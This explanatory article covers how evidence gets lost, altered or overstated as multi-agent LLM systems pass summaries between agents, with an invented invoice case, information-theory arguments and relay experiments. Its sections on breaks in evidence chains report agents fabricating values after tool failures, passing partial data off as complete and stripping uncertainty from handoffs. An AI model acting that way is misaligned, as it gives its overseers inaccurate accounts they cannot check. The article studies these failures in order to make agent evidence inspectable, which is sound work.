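# Whether AI agents' summaries hide gaps in their evidence, and how to make that evidence inspectable

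## How evidence passes through a team of AI agents

An AI agent is a large language model (LLM) that works on a task in several steps, using tools such as web search, program code or a database. At each step the model reads what the last tool returned and chooses what to do next. Engineers often shorten this to "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", the wording in Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025).

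Developers often give a large task to a team of agents, one of which, the orchestrator, splits up the work and combines what the others return. In the research product that Anthropic describes, a lead agent plans a search strategy and starts subagents, which investigate different parts of the question at the same time and send back their findings. The lead agent then either starts more subagents or writes up the results, and a separate agent adds the citations. On an internal test, a team of 2025 models outperformed a single agent running the team's strongest model by 90.2%.

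A handoff is the passing of work from one agent to another, usually as a short text. Some software uses the word more narrowly. In OpenAI's developer guide *Orchestration and handoffs*, a handoff gives a specialist agent control of the conversation, whereas a manager agent that calls on specialists and keeps control of the final answer uses "agents as tools". This section uses the wider sense because evidence can go missing in either arrangement. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, point out that a handoff transfers responsibility as well as information, because the receiving agent uses what it is given as a premise for its next search, calculation or sentence. That agent seldom receives the record itself, meaning the sources, tool outputs and messages on which the work is based.

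### Why agents pass on summaries

Handing over the whole record would avoid much of the trouble, but a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. This limit, called the context window, is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A larger window only partly solves the problem. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes "context rot", in which the model recalls information less accurately as the number of tokens in the window grows. The decline is gentler in some models than in others, but it appears in all of them. A subagent may therefore work through tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000. A 1,500-token summary of 50,000 tokens is 97% shorter than the text the subagent read.

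Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, a current manual for building such teams, explains that the orchestrator receives only a subagent's final message, not its tool calls or their results. Unless the developer instructs it to keep the wording, the orchestrator may summarise that message again in its answer, so the user can be reading a summary of a summary even with only two levels of agents.

Cost is another reason not to copy every tool output into every agent's context. By Anthropic's count, an agent already uses about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a team of agents about fifteen times as many. The reader's time is scarcer still, since a manager who had to go through every page the agents read would gain little from using them. In *From Fluent to Verifiable*, Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue that although an agent produces a report in minutes, a careful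 reader must then work out which passage supports which sentence, and that this is a greater burden than the reading itself.

A single agent that works for a long time reaches the same limit, and developers usually handle it with compaction. As the conversation nears the end of the window, the model summarises it, the software drops the older messages, and the agent continues from the summary. This is in effect a handoff from the agent to itself. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes how developers can replace the standard summarising instructions when the default summary drops something that a later turn needs. OpenAI's compacted item is encrypted and not meant for people to read, so a reviewer cannot tell from it what information the agent still had.

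Some losses are avoidable. Anthropic's software marks a subagent's output as partial when the subagent reaches its turn limit, though the mark helps only if every later agent passes it on. The company's engineers also recommend that subagents store large results in files and pass on a reference, to avoid what they call a "game of telephone".

### An invented example: 600 invoices out of 1,000

An evidence chain is the series of steps that connects a claim in the final text to its sources or measurements. A break is a point in the chain where evidence is missing, altered or invalid, or does not support the next step. The following case is invented, but each part resembles something that happens in working systems.

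A company will extend a credit arrangement only if fewer than 3% of the invoices under it are overdue. There are 1,000 invoices, and a manager asks a team of agents for the overdue rate. The retrieval agent requests all 1,000 from the billing database. The database returns 600 and a truncation flag, a field indicating that more records exist. The retrieval agent passes the 600 on as "the invoices" without mentioning the flag. An analyst agent counts 12 overdue. A writing agent turns the count into a report, and the manager approves the extension.

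| Step | What arrives | What goes on | Check against what arrived | Truncation flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval agent | 600 of 1,000 invoices, with flag | 600 records, labelled "the invoices" | All 600 are genuine and unchanged | **Disappears here** |
| Analyst agent | 600 records | "12 are overdue, or 2%" | 12 ÷ 600 = 2.0% | Absent |
| Writing agent | "12 are overdue, or 2%" | "The overdue rate is 2%, below the 3% limit" | 2% is below 3% | Absent |
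| Manager | The report | Approval | The rule permits approval below 3% | Absent |

The 400 invoices that never arrived include 40 overdue ones, so the true count is 12 + 40 = 52 and the true rate is 5.2%, well over the limit.

Every step after the retrieval agent's handoff is correct for the data received. A reviewer who repeats the division gets 2%, and one who compares the report with the analyst's note finds that they agree. A reviewer can find the error only by comparing the 600 with the 1,000 or by opening the database's response and seeing the flag. The information needed for either check is in the record but not in the report.

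If the analyst agent had seen the flag, it could not have answered the manager's question. The overdue rate would be 1.2% if none of the 400 missing invoices were overdue and 41.2% if all of them were. Eighteen overdue invoices among the 400 would have brought the total to 30 and the rate to the limit.

A sample of 600 out of 1,000 would be ample if the database had chosen it at random. A random 600 from this set would contain about 31 overdue invoices rather than 12, and the agents would have reported a rate near 5%. But databases tend to return the first part of an ordered list. The payment company Stripe's *List all invoices* is typical. According to Stripe's developer reference, it returns the newest invoices first, 10 at a time by default and at most 100, with a field that shows whether more remain. An agent that stopped after six pages of 100 would have the 600 newest invoices and miss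 the oldest, which have had the most time to become overdue.

*Agents Don't Paginate* (Petrova, Mazniak and State, 2026) examined the logs of one piece of software that connects coding agents to outside services, and found no case in which an agent asked for the second part of an over-long response. That result did not carry over to two other collections of logs, so it doesn't describe agents in general. Tools cut long responses deliberately. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* recommends splitting or shortening them, and Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had a default cap of 25,000 tokens per response when the guide appeared. The guide also advises developers who shorten a response to add instructions that steer the agent towards a better search.

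*Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) gives an almost identical example from its audit of scientific tools, in which an interface returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records and the agent reports them as "the records". A silent failure is a step that fails or returns partial data without reporting an error. In the invoice case, the database did report the cut, but the retrieval agent didn't pass that report on. The two cases need different repairs. An agent can pass on a flag it receives, but when the tool gives no sign of a cut, someone has to change the tool or compare its output with an independent count.

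### Five kinds of break

The missing invoices are an example of *evidence never gathered*. In a cruder form, a tool returns nothing usable and the agent makes up a value. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) reports that agents assert such a value, or invent a reason for withholding one, in 10–25% of cases, depending on the prompt. It attributes this almost entirely to whether the tool's response signals the failure. Partial data seem to be more dangerous than outright refusals. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that agents mostly admitted failure when a tool refused outright, but confidently fabricated in up to 38% of runs when it returned incomplete results.

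The flag is an example of *evidence lost in a handoff*, because one agent had it and the next did not. Shortening a text is enough to cause this. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) examines what happens to restrictions as they pass between agents. It lists dropped fields among the effects of compression, along with instructions to stop that become caveats. Experimenters can measure such losses by comparing the text before and after a handoff.

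*Altered evidence* arrives in a changed form. If the analyst's "12 of 600" had reached the writing agent as "12 of 1,000", the report would have given a rate of 1.2% and overstated how much the agents had checked. Running summaries can alter rules as well as numbers. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) describes a case in which an agent's summary of its own work turned a rejection into a nonexistent approval requirement. Invented restrictions appeared in 1.2–2.4% of the readable summaries and invented permissions in 0.1–1.3%. These figures may be too low because the AI readers that confirmed the cases looked only at summaries that a set of rules had already flagged.

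Evidence can also reach the final text intact and still be *cited for a claim it does not support*. The invoice report might link its 2% to a genuine ledger that lists only paid invoices. One cause, according to Rasheed and colleagues, is that search tools rank passages by how closely they match the topic of the query. A query about whether a treatment reduces a symptom brings up papers that mention both, including papers that found no such effect, and a citation to one of those papers looks right to anyone who does not open it.

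The remaining kind is *evidence stated with more certainty than it had*. Suppose the analyst agent had written "about 2%, though the list may be incomplete" and the writing agent had kept only "2%". Shi and colleagues call this confidence laundering. An agent may find two readings of a document almost equally likely, but the form it fills in has room for only one value, so the next agent cannot tell whether that value was a firm finding or a close choice.

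These kinds overlap, and one fault often causes another. In the invoice example, some evidence was never gathered and a flag was lost in a handoff, so the report gave an unqualified "2%" that the data did not support. Losing the flag did the most harm because it turned an ordinary break into a hidden break, which a reader cannot detect from the final text alone. If the report had read "2% of the 600 invoices retrieved; 400 are missing", the data would have been just as incomplete, but the manager would have known to wait.

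Adding another agent to review the draft may not help. Rasheed and colleagues observe that reviewer agents often work from the same evidence as the writer, so they confirm that the text is consistent with itself and miss errors made earlier in the chain. A reviewer given only the analyst's note and the report would have approved the 2% figure.

### Wrong answers and right answers without support

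If the missing 400 invoices had contained 8 overdue ones instead of 40, the total would have been 20 out of 1,000, and the true rate would have been exactly 2%, as reported. A test that scores only final answers would count this run as a success, even though the agents still saw only 600 invoices, the flag still vanished, and the manager still had no grounds for confidence.

Conversely, an answer can be wrong but traceable. If a clerk had entered the wrong due dates in the billing database, the agents could retrieve all 1,000 invoices, count them correctly and still report a false rate. Because every step is open to view, a reviewer could trace the error back to the faulty entries and correct them.

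*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on recording what agents do, makes the same distinction, noting that even a correct answer does not reveal which evidence supported it. It also distinguishes influence from support. A tool output can sway an agent's decision without justifying it, and a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action while supporting nothing. So even with a complete log of the agents' steps, a reviewer would still have to work out what supports the 2%. The reviewer needs provenance, which is information about where something came from and what happened to it on the way, and claim-level links, which tie each claim to the particular evidence for or against it. Researchers often store both as a graph.

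An evidence chain is inspectable when a reviewer can follow it back to the record with reasonable effort. In the invoice case, a single link from the "2%" to the database's response, including its flag, might be enough, provided that the manager or an auditor (a person or AI system that checks claims against the record after the work is done) opened it and understood the flag. Storing such links costs money and following them takes attention, so their value depends on two empirical questions: how often breaks in the chain stay hidden from someone who reads only the final text, and whether auditors and decision-makers make fewer errors when the chain is inspectable.

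## What theory and human precedent predict

James March and Herbert Simon described this problem in human organisations in their 1958 book *Organizations*, a founding text of organisation theory. They called it uncertainty absorption, which happens when someone draws inferences from evidence and passes on the inferences instead of the evidence. In one of their examples, staff edit survey questionnaires in several rounds until only printed tables remain, and a reader of the tables cannot see which answers were illegible or ambiguous.

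March and Simon pointed out that someone who receives only the inference can hardly judge whether it is correct, and so has to trust the sender. This gives influence to whoever is closest to the raw facts. In the invoice example, the retrieval agent had that influence. By labelling 600 records "the invoices", the agent settled a question the manager did not know was open.

### Why a later reader cannot recover what a summary dropped

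Information theory puts the point exactly. The mutual information of two quantities, written I(X;Y), is the number of bits by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. Suppose that Y depends on X, and that Z depends on X only through Y. The data processing inequality then holds:

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

If the final report is written from the retrieval agent's note alone, it cannot contain more information about the state of the billing database than the note does, however capable the later agents are.

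The proof starts from the fact that Z adds no information about X once Y is known, so Y and Z together hold no more information about X than Y alone. By the chain rule, this gives I(X;Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z). The last term cannot be negative, so Z cannot hold more information about X than Y does. That term is the information about X that Y would still add for someone who already had Z, so it is also the most that a reader of the report could learn about X by going back to the note.

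Suppose half of all such database requests return truncated lists. The truncation flag then provides one bit of information about whether the list is complete. If the retrieval agent writes the same note either way, the note provides zero bits about completeness, and so does everything later agents derive from it.

The inequality does not cover information from outside the chain, such as an independent count of the invoices or a direct look at the record. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) applies the inequality to successive rounds of messages between agents and proves that input drawn directly from the evidence never lowers the total information. Such input raises the total whenever it contains something about the evidence that the earlier messages lacked. A weaker remedy is to show later agents the original question again. *The Decomposition Tax* (2026) reports losses of up to 40 accuracy points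 at the interfaces between stages, and it also compares pipelines with and without this remedy.

Shortening a text doesn't always remove information that matters. If the manager wants to know the overdue rate, a summary can give the number of overdue invoices and leave out their order without losing anything relevant. *The Reasoning Trap* overgeneralizes by treating the loss as certain whenever different inputs can produce the same output, as they can in a majority vote or a summary. It is still hard to decide what to keep, because the agent writing the summary has to guess which questions will come up later.

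### Limits on delegated decisions

*On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) extends this reasoning from information to decisions. It models a team of agents as a network in which evidence enters at certain points, messages travel along the links, and the last agent acts. No such network does better than a single decision-maker who sees all the evidence entering the network and uses it as well as possible. If all the agents work from the same evidence and the final message has a fixed maximum size, designing the team amounts to choosing how to compress the evidence.

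They also calculate what the compression costs. Let Y now stand for the correct answer, H for the information the team had, and M for what reaches the final decision. Under logarithmic scoring, which penalises a forecaster according to how little probability the forecast gave to the truth, the cost is I(Y;H|M). Along a chain of messages M₀, M₁, … , M_L, in which M₀ is the original evidence, the costs add up:

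total loss = I(Y;M₀|M₁) + I(Y;M₁|M₂) + … + I(Y;M_{L−1}|M_L)

Each term is zero or positive, so a later stage cannot recover what an earlier one lost. A stage that keeps the information that matters has a term of zero, so a long chain of such stages does no worse than a short one. Ao and colleagues conclude that the number of agents and the length of their transcripts are poor guides to reliability.

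The formula gives the direction of the effect but not its size, and measured sizes differ greatly. In the test reported with the formula, accuracy fell from 90.7% for one agent to 22.5% for a relay of five. But *Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026) found that a strong model told to pass on every fact still had at least 97.3% of them after six handoffs.

The theory also assumes a perfect decision-maker, but real models use long inputs unevenly. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) accounts for this by treating the poorly used input as a degraded copy of the full one. When the degradation is bad enough, a well-organised team can recover more of the relevant information than one overloaded agent, though never more than the full input contained. Teams can also gather more evidence. Anthropic's team of research agents outperformed a single agent, which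 is consistent with the theory because its subagents ran their own searches. Ao and colleagues suspect that many reported advantages of teams come from such extra information rather than from dividing the work.

For the same reason, a reviewer agent that only rereads the final message cannot raise the best achievable result, but a program test or an outside check can. Rereading may still help a real model that missed something the first time. In experiments by Ao and colleagues, a lookup tool raised accuracy from 24.3% to 82.7% on questions about fictional entities that the model could not have known about. Access to Wikipedia did not help on general-knowledge questions, where the model scored 90.7% alone and 87.2% with access.

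The paper also gives the rule that a system should call in a person when the expected loss from acting automatically exceeds the expected loss from review, including the review's cost and delay. The rule can only use the information available at the last stage. In the invoice case that information was "2%, below the 3% limit", which gave no reason to call anyone. Someone who knew how often flags disappear could trust all such reports a little less, but could not tell which ones were missing a flag.

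### Confidence laundering

A handoff can leave an agent's answer intact but lose information about how uncertain the agent was. In their June 2026 argument about confidence laundering, Shi and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that must choose among three search queries. In one case the agent assigns the queries probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, and in another 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. It sends the most likely query, so the search tool receives the same text both times. The agent's uncertainty, measured as entropy, is 0.33 bits in the first case and 1.58 bits in the second, almost the maximum for three options. Any later estimate of reliability that uses only the query must be the same for both cases.

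The form of the message can then make the problem worse, because a complete tool call looks ready to run and a filled-in field looks as if someone had checked it. One of the paper's examples is a question about where the composer of *The Dark Knight*'s soundtrack was born. The search results may name two composers, Hans Zimmer and James Newton Howard. If the agent passes on only that Zimmer composed the soundtrack and was born in Germany, the next agent receives a guess about which man the question meant as if it were settled.

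Ao and colleagues' formulas can be used to calculate such a loss. Suppose an agent answers "yes" in two equally common situations, and is right 90% of the time in one and 60% in the other. A reader who sees only "yes" has to assume 75% accuracy, and will be wrong a quarter of the time if they accept every answer. The loss is about 0.09 bits per answer, which is small, but it matters to a manager who wants 80% confidence before acting. If the manager could tell the two situations apart, they could act on the stronger answers and have the weaker ones checked. Otherwise, they must have every answer checked or accept a lower standard for all of them.

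That one value cannot convey a whole set of probabilities is a matter of logic. Whether receiving agents trust such values too much, and how often this changes a result, is an empirical question, and Shi and colleagues offer only limited evidence on it. They had a very small model, Qwen-1.5B, answer multi-step questions by web search, 20 times each, and labelled a question uncertain when the answers scattered over many different meanings. They then measured how well a classifier could tell uncertain questions from stable ones using only what the handoff contained. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored:

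| What the handoff contained | Score |
|---|---|
| The answer alone | 0.618 |
| The answer and a numerical uncertainty score | 0.667 |
| The answer and a written description of the doubt | 0.785 |
| The answer and data from the model's internal state | 0.874 |

The comparison concerns whether doubt can be recovered, and no agent had to make a decision. In a separate comparison in the paper, several models were less overconfident when they received an uncertainty signal. The paper favours passing on internal data, but acknowledges that this is harder to interpret and may require access to the model's internals. For a human reviewer, the gain from a plain written description is the more useful finding.

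A direct test would keep the answer fixed and vary only whether the message includes a warning that the answer is doubtful. The experimenter would count how often the receiving agent accepts a wrong answer and how often it wastes effort checking a right one. Shi and colleagues propose similar measures, along with how far an error spreads. Their argument would be much weaker if receiving agents behaved the same with and without the warning, or if they caught doubtful answers equally well through their own checks. Such checks are sometimes possible. For example, an agent that repeats the search for the soundtrack instead of relying on the message will find both composers.

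### Three agents, one source

False confidence can also arise when every agent reports accurately. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false before anyone looks, and that a supporting source is three times as likely to turn up if the claim is true as if it is false. Statisticians call this factor of three the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by it once for each independent source, so the same three agreeing agents can justify very different levels of confidence:

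| Independent sources behind the three reports | Odds that the claim is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| Two | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| Three | 27 to 1 | 96% |

A reader who mistakes three repetitions of one source for three independent sources will put the chance of error at 3.6% when it is 25%.

Having several agents read the same source helps guard against misreading. Suppose the source supports the claim with probability 0.75 if the claim is true and 0.25 if it is false, and that each agent independently reports the source correctly nine times out of ten. A single report in favour then has probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 if the claim is true and 0.30 if it is false, a ratio of 2.33. Three such reports have a ratio of 2.99. If the claim was initially as likely to be true as false, one report raises its probability to 70% and three raise it to just under 75%.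 Adding more readers cannot raise it past 75%. Even this gain depends on the agents making different mistakes, and Ao and colleagues note that the planners, workers and critics in a team often come from the same model family and read overlapping material.

In their small comparison of this kind, two agents that both searched Wikipedia scored 89.8%, as did a pair that split the work between Wikipedia and Semantic Scholar, an index of research papers. The model had scored slightly higher without any search, so a second source had little to add, and the tie doesn't show whether varied sources help.

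A decision-maker needs to know how many sources support a claim, but a sentence such as "three agents confirmed this" gives only the number of agents. An agent that repeats another agent's claim raises that number without adding a source. If all three confirmations go back to one document, links from each claim to its source would show this.

### How human citation chains break

Different documents making the same claim may also share a single source, or have none. Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025), in *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, traced two claims that appear at the start of many papers on farming and water: that irrigation produces 40% of the world's crops, and that it accounts for 70% of freshwater withdrawals. They collected 3,693 documents from 1966 to 2024 that made one of these claims or were cited in support of it, 768 for the crop claim and 2,925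 for the water claim. They then mapped the supporting citations for each claim as a network and followed them to see where they led.

In the food network, 40% of citation paths ended in a document that did not contain the claim. Another 40% ended in one that made the claim without citing a source or presenting data. In the water network, each share was 30%. These are shares of paths, not documents, so a document that ends many paths is counted many times. Only about 1.5% of the documents cited in support contained original data.

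Several of the breaks resemble those in the invoice example. Authors cited a United Nations water report at least six times for the 40% figure, which the report does not contain. One paper supported the 70% figure with 23 citations, which led to 39 citation paths that never reached original data. Some authors changed the meaning by describing withdrawn water, part of which flows back, as consumed.

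Even when citations do lead to the data, the data may be weak evidence. Authors most often cited Aquastat, a database of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. Its figures on irrigated grain have covered 47 countries since 1995, none of them in Europe or the Americas, and nearly all the values are imputed rather than measured.

The study also provides evidence about confidence laundering. A hedged claim became a flat one along 9% of paths, as when "40–45%" turned into "40%", while a flat claim became a hedged one along about 8%. Repetition by human authors therefore did not change certainty in only one direction. Experimenters could test whether agents differ from people by systematically turning hedged claims into flat ones.

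Puy and colleagues then recalculated both figures from the available datasets and models. The irrigated share of wheat and maize ranged from 18% to 50%, with 80% of the simulations below 40%. Irrigation's share of water withdrawals ranged from 45% to 90%. The familiar 70% may be close to the truth, but most of the citations given for it would not help a reader check it.

*Micropublications* (Clark, Ciccarese and Goble, 2014) summarises an earlier case from medicine, Greenberg's analysis of more than 300 publications on a single neuromuscular disorder. Greenberg found that distortion built up from citation to citation, until reviews in reputable journals presented claims as fact that ultimately had no evidence behind them. The paper also reports Simkin and Roychowdhury's finding that authors had copied most of the citations in one sample from other papers' reference lists. Twenty papers that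 cite a source may therefore represent far fewer than twenty readings of it. The irrigation study and Greenberg's each follow a few beliefs within one field, so their percentages cannot be generalised to all citations, still less to handoffs between agents.

### What is new with agents

Broken chains of evidence existed before AI agents, but agents leave less time to notice them. The irrigation figures circulated for half a century, and anyone could have challenged them in that time, though few people did. A team of agents can complete all its handoffs in minutes, and a decision may follow immediately.

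The intermediate steps are also harder to examine afterwards when agents produce them. Puy and colleagues could reconstruct their networks because publishers and libraries had kept most of the documents, though 11% of paths still ended at a document they could not obtain. A note from one agent to another may disappear when the session ends unless a developer has arranged to save it.

People who receive a colleague's conclusion can ask how sure the colleague was, and they usually know something of that person's track record. An orchestrator may have only a subagent's last message. If it asks for an explanation later, it gets newly written text that may not match what happened. A second copy of the same model may also repeat the first one's mistake, because it lacks the different education and habits that a second human reader brings.

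Agents have some advantages over people. Zeng found that strong models can copy facts through many handoffs with little loss, though faithful copying also preserves errors. When he planted a wrong name in messages between weak models, it survived to the end in 83–100% of chains. Software can store every query, tool output and message as it occurs, which scholars have never done for their own reading and note-taking. Researchers can also rerun an agent's handoff hundreds of times, removing one fact or adding one caveat, and count what reaches the end.

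## Experiments on passing information from agent to agent

The oldest way to study handoffs is the game of telephone. An experimenter gives a text to the first player, each player writes a version for the next, and the experimenter compares the last version with the original. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett published such experiments with people in 1932. In 2024 and 2025, several groups repeated the game with language models, which retold or translated a text until it had drifted from the original. These "broken telephone" studies are now mainly of historical interest, because the models were weaker than today's and most of the studies had no fixed list of facts for scoring the last version.

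The outcome also depended on the wording of the prompt. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of 576 simulations of human social behaviour, reran one such experiment, in which 15 agents passed along a message. The original prompt told each agent to do this "as accurately as possible". When that phrase was removed, the message drifted from its original meaning significantly faster. The drift did not differ significantly from that of agents told to be "as inaccurate as possible", but with a p-value of 0.079 this is weak evidence that the two were equal. The rerun used GPT-3.5, an old model, and an automatic similarity measure that cannot show which facts were lost, but the result is still a warning that a fidelity score depends on the prompt as well as the model.

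### Copying stated facts

In Zeng's relay study of July 2026, a program wrote short work briefs, each from twelve invented facts, such as who owns a ticket, how many days remain and which change nobody may reverse. Each agent saw only the previous message and had to restate the complete brief. After every handoff, a strong model read the message and answered twelve questions, and a program compared its answers with the original facts. Because the facts were invented, the model could not answer from general knowledge.

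The agents wrote in one of five formats. Two were prose, one free and the other with an instruction to convey every fact and keep names, numbers and codes word for word. The others were JSON (a common format for structured data) with six fixed fields, lines of the form "subject, predicate, object", and plain lines pairing a label with a value. The strong relay model was DeepSeek-v4-flash, and the 97.3% mentioned earlier was its lowest score in any format after six handoffs. Prose with the precision instruction lost nothing and used 143 tokens per message, against 194 for JSON. The other formats lost little, mostly when the first agent converted the brief, and only free prose kept drifting afterwards.

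Real agents do other work while they relay information, so Zeng also had each agent first explain which part of the brief was most urgent. The strong model's messages grew by 24–53%, but the share of facts that survived changed by less than two percentage points.

The choice of format mattered much more for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, small enough to run on an ordinary computer. With the precision instruction, it kept 96% of the facts after one handoff and 82% after six. With JSON, it kept only 80% after the first handoff but then lost only five more points. With subject–predicate–object lines, it ended at 61%. A fixed set of fields apparently makes a weak model lose some facts at the start but helps it keep the rest. Developers often use small models in these relays to save money, and a single one can lose facts that the stronger models preserved.

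Agents can copy errors as faithfully as facts. In the small model's chains, Zeng replaced the name of a ticket's owner after the third handoff and let the chain continue. The false name survived in 83–100% of chains across the five formats, and the true name survived in 86–100% of matching chains without the swap. The agents could not have corrected the error, because nothing else in the message implied the right name. The swap did no detectable damage to the other eleven facts. Zeng did not repeat this test with the strong model, but that model keeps nearly everything it receives, so it would be unlikely to drop a false name by accident.

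Agents lose far more information when they can choose what to keep. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) sent a 195-word news article about library renovations through chains of 100 agents, all running Gemini 3.0 Flash. Each agent was told to "share the important parts" with the next. On average, 8.8 of the 26 tracked details survived. Most of the loss came within the first 20 handoffs, and the article shrank to about 50 words. A final agent told to write for a human reader recovered none of the lost details, as one would expect from the data processing inequality.

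The two experiments differ in model, text and length of chain, so we can't attribute the whole gap between their results to the instruction. But the instruction is the most obvious difference, and an effect from it would be consistent with the older rerun. Zeng attributes steep drops in accuracy, like the one in the five-agent relay described earlier, to stages that transform the content, whereas his own agents only had to restate it.

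### Passing on what an agent has worked out

The facts in a brief are already written as sentences that someone can copy. But much of what an agent finds during an investigation becomes clear only when someone compares it with other observations, and the agent has to write its summary before then.

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, November 2026) tests this situation with 56 small text-based worlds that have hidden rules. An agent reads a screen, replies with a few actions and reads the next screen. Its "life" ends when it runs out of moves, breaks a rule that stops everything, or reaches the goal. The agent does not know the goal, but a row of five marks shows its progress, and its score is the highest mark it reaches.

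One world has two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps can be off, dim, bright or blinking, and their states show how the agent must set the dials. One button starts an operation, and the other completes it if the dials are set correctly and the agent has made one further move first. A life ends after three moves without a correct completion. The screen doesn't explain these rules, so an agent that sees a lamp change or its life end must infer which move caused it. Every life starts from a different layout, so the rules help the next player but a list of successful moves does not.

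The designer of each world stated all its rules in a note of at most 300 characters, so the rules fit into the space that agents later get. With this note, even the weakest of the six models reached the goal in 95.8% of lives, compared with 0.6% without it. An agent that scores badly therefore does so because it doesn't know the rules, rather than because it can't apply them.

Liu then compared one agent that played eight lives and remembered them all with a chain of eight agents that played one life each. Each agent in the chain passed a note of at most 300 characters to the next. All six models did worse in the chain. OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol, for example, reached the goal in 74% of its later lives when it kept its memory and in 57% when it worked from notes. Between 19% and 48% of what a model gained from experience was lost in the chain. By the end, the chain did about as well as a single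 agent had after four lives for four of the models, and after two and a half or three lives for the other two.

Stronger models lost a smaller share. The two strongest lost almost nothing in worlds whose rules are clear at once, but a good deal in worlds where an indicator's meaning becomes clear only after several attempts. For gpt-6.1-sol, the average loss was 0.03 marks in worlds that the remembering agent solved within two lives, 0.62 in those it solved in the third or fourth, and 1.01 in those it solved later or never. Weaker models learned little in the hardest worlds even with a full memory, so they had little to pass on there. They lost the most in worlds that the stronger models found easy.

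### Summaries of summaries

The chain differs from the single agent in three ways. The agent changes, the past shrinks to 300 characters, and each writer sees only the previous note and one life. Liu separated these with two further arrangements. In one, the agents still played from a 300-character note, but the writer of each note could read the complete record of all earlier lives. In the other there were no notes, and each new agent received that record itself. These are the average scores of gpt-6.1-sol in lives five to eight, on the ten worlds where its loss was largest:

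| Arrangement | What the player receives | What the note's writer can read | Marks out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relay (R) | A 300-character note | The previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| Compaction relay (C) | A 300-character note | The record of every life so far | 3.47 |
| Record relay (F) | The record of every earlier life | No note | 4.29 |
| Memory (M) | Its own complete history | No note | 4.24 |

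Each arrangement differs from its neighbour in one respect, so the total loss splits into three parts:

M − R = (M − F) + (F − C) + (C − R)

2.59 = −0.05 + 0.82 + 1.82

The first part, M − F, is the loss from changing the agent. It is practically zero, so a new agent that reads the whole record does about as well as the original agent. The second, F − C, is the loss from shortening a full record to 300 characters once. The third, C − R, is the loss from basing each note on the previous note instead of on the record. It accounts for 1.82 of the total loss of 2.59, or 70%.

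For gpt-6-astra, the strongest model in the test, the corresponding figure is 82%. This needs some care because new agents with the full record scored about half a mark higher than the agent with its own memory, which makes the net loss smaller and the percentage larger. Repetition accounts for about 60% of the two compression losses combined. For the weaker gpt-5.6-terra, repetition accounts for 40% of the loss, and a single compression loses slightly more because that model is worse at summarising a full record.

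The results for the ten selected worlds may also overstate the effect. Liu picked the worlds in which each model had lost most, and some of those losses will have been bad luck that a rerun would reduce anyway. The results for all 56 worlds do not have this problem. Across them, access to the record raised gpt-6.1-sol's score from 3.77 to 4.16 marks, recovering most (61%) of the 0.64 marks it had lost. This effect is somewhat smaller than on the selected worlds.

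A better prompt did not have the same effect. On the ten worlds, asking gpt-6.1-sol to revise the inherited note instead of writing a new one raised its score only from 1.65 to 1.98. A ledger of what it had confirmed, ruled out and left open scored 1.57, and a 600-character ledger scored 1.95, against 2.48 for an ordinary note of that length. With 1,500 characters, asking the writer to mark which rules it had verified and to record what it could not explain gave 3.49, against 3.83 for the ordinary request. More space did help, since an ordinary 1,500-character note scored slightly higher than a 300-character note by a writer who had read the whole record (3.83 against 3.47), but allowing 3,000 characters brought no further gain.

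A second model read the notes and marked each of a world's rules as right, wrong or absent. When gpt-6.1-sol's note stated a rule correctly, the next note did too in 89% of cases. When the rule was absent, the next note supplied it in only 14% of cases. When the rule was wrong, it was still wrong in the next note in 60% of cases and corrected in 16%. In the worlds with large losses, about two thirds of the statements in the notes described events in a single life, and only 16% were true rules. Agents recorded what they had seen because they had not yet worked out what it meant.

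These results are more consistent with Zeng's than the headline numbers suggest. One model in Zeng's experiment copied the facts almost perfectly. Its successor was the weakest of the six models in Liu's experiment, where it lost 39% of what it had learned. Strong models copy stated facts almost perfectly when they have enough room and are told to keep everything, but they copy less reliably when space is tight and they don't have that instruction. If each rule had an 89% chance of surviving each handoff, only about half the rules would remain after six handoffs, unless a later writer restored some.

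The difference matters for evidence chains. In the invoice example, the truncation flag was a stated fact, and an instruction to pass on every field would probably have saved it. Suppose instead that the database gives no flag, and that five agents each fetch a different customer's invoices and receive exactly 100. A single list of 100 looks complete, but five of them suggest that the database caps results at 100. If each agent reports only how many invoices are overdue, the orchestrator never sees the five totals together, even though no agent has left out anything it knew to be important.

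The remedy is therefore to keep the record outside the agents' limited context and let whoever writes the next summary read it. Many systems instead have an agent repeatedly compact its own conversation, so it writes summaries of summaries, as the relay agents did. Rereading the whole record does use more tokens. If the record doesn't fit in the writer's context window, Liu recommends a longer summary.

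His worlds are small and artificial, and he does not claim that the size of the loss carries over to real work. The code is not public, so other researchers cannot yet rerun the experiment. Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West (2019) ran an earlier, independent experiment with people, described in *Message Distortion in Information Cascades*. Crowd workers shortened the abstracts of 16 medical papers from about 2,000 characters to 1,000, then 500, 250, 125 and 64. In one arrangement, each worker shortened the previous worker's summary. In the other, every worker started from the original abstract.

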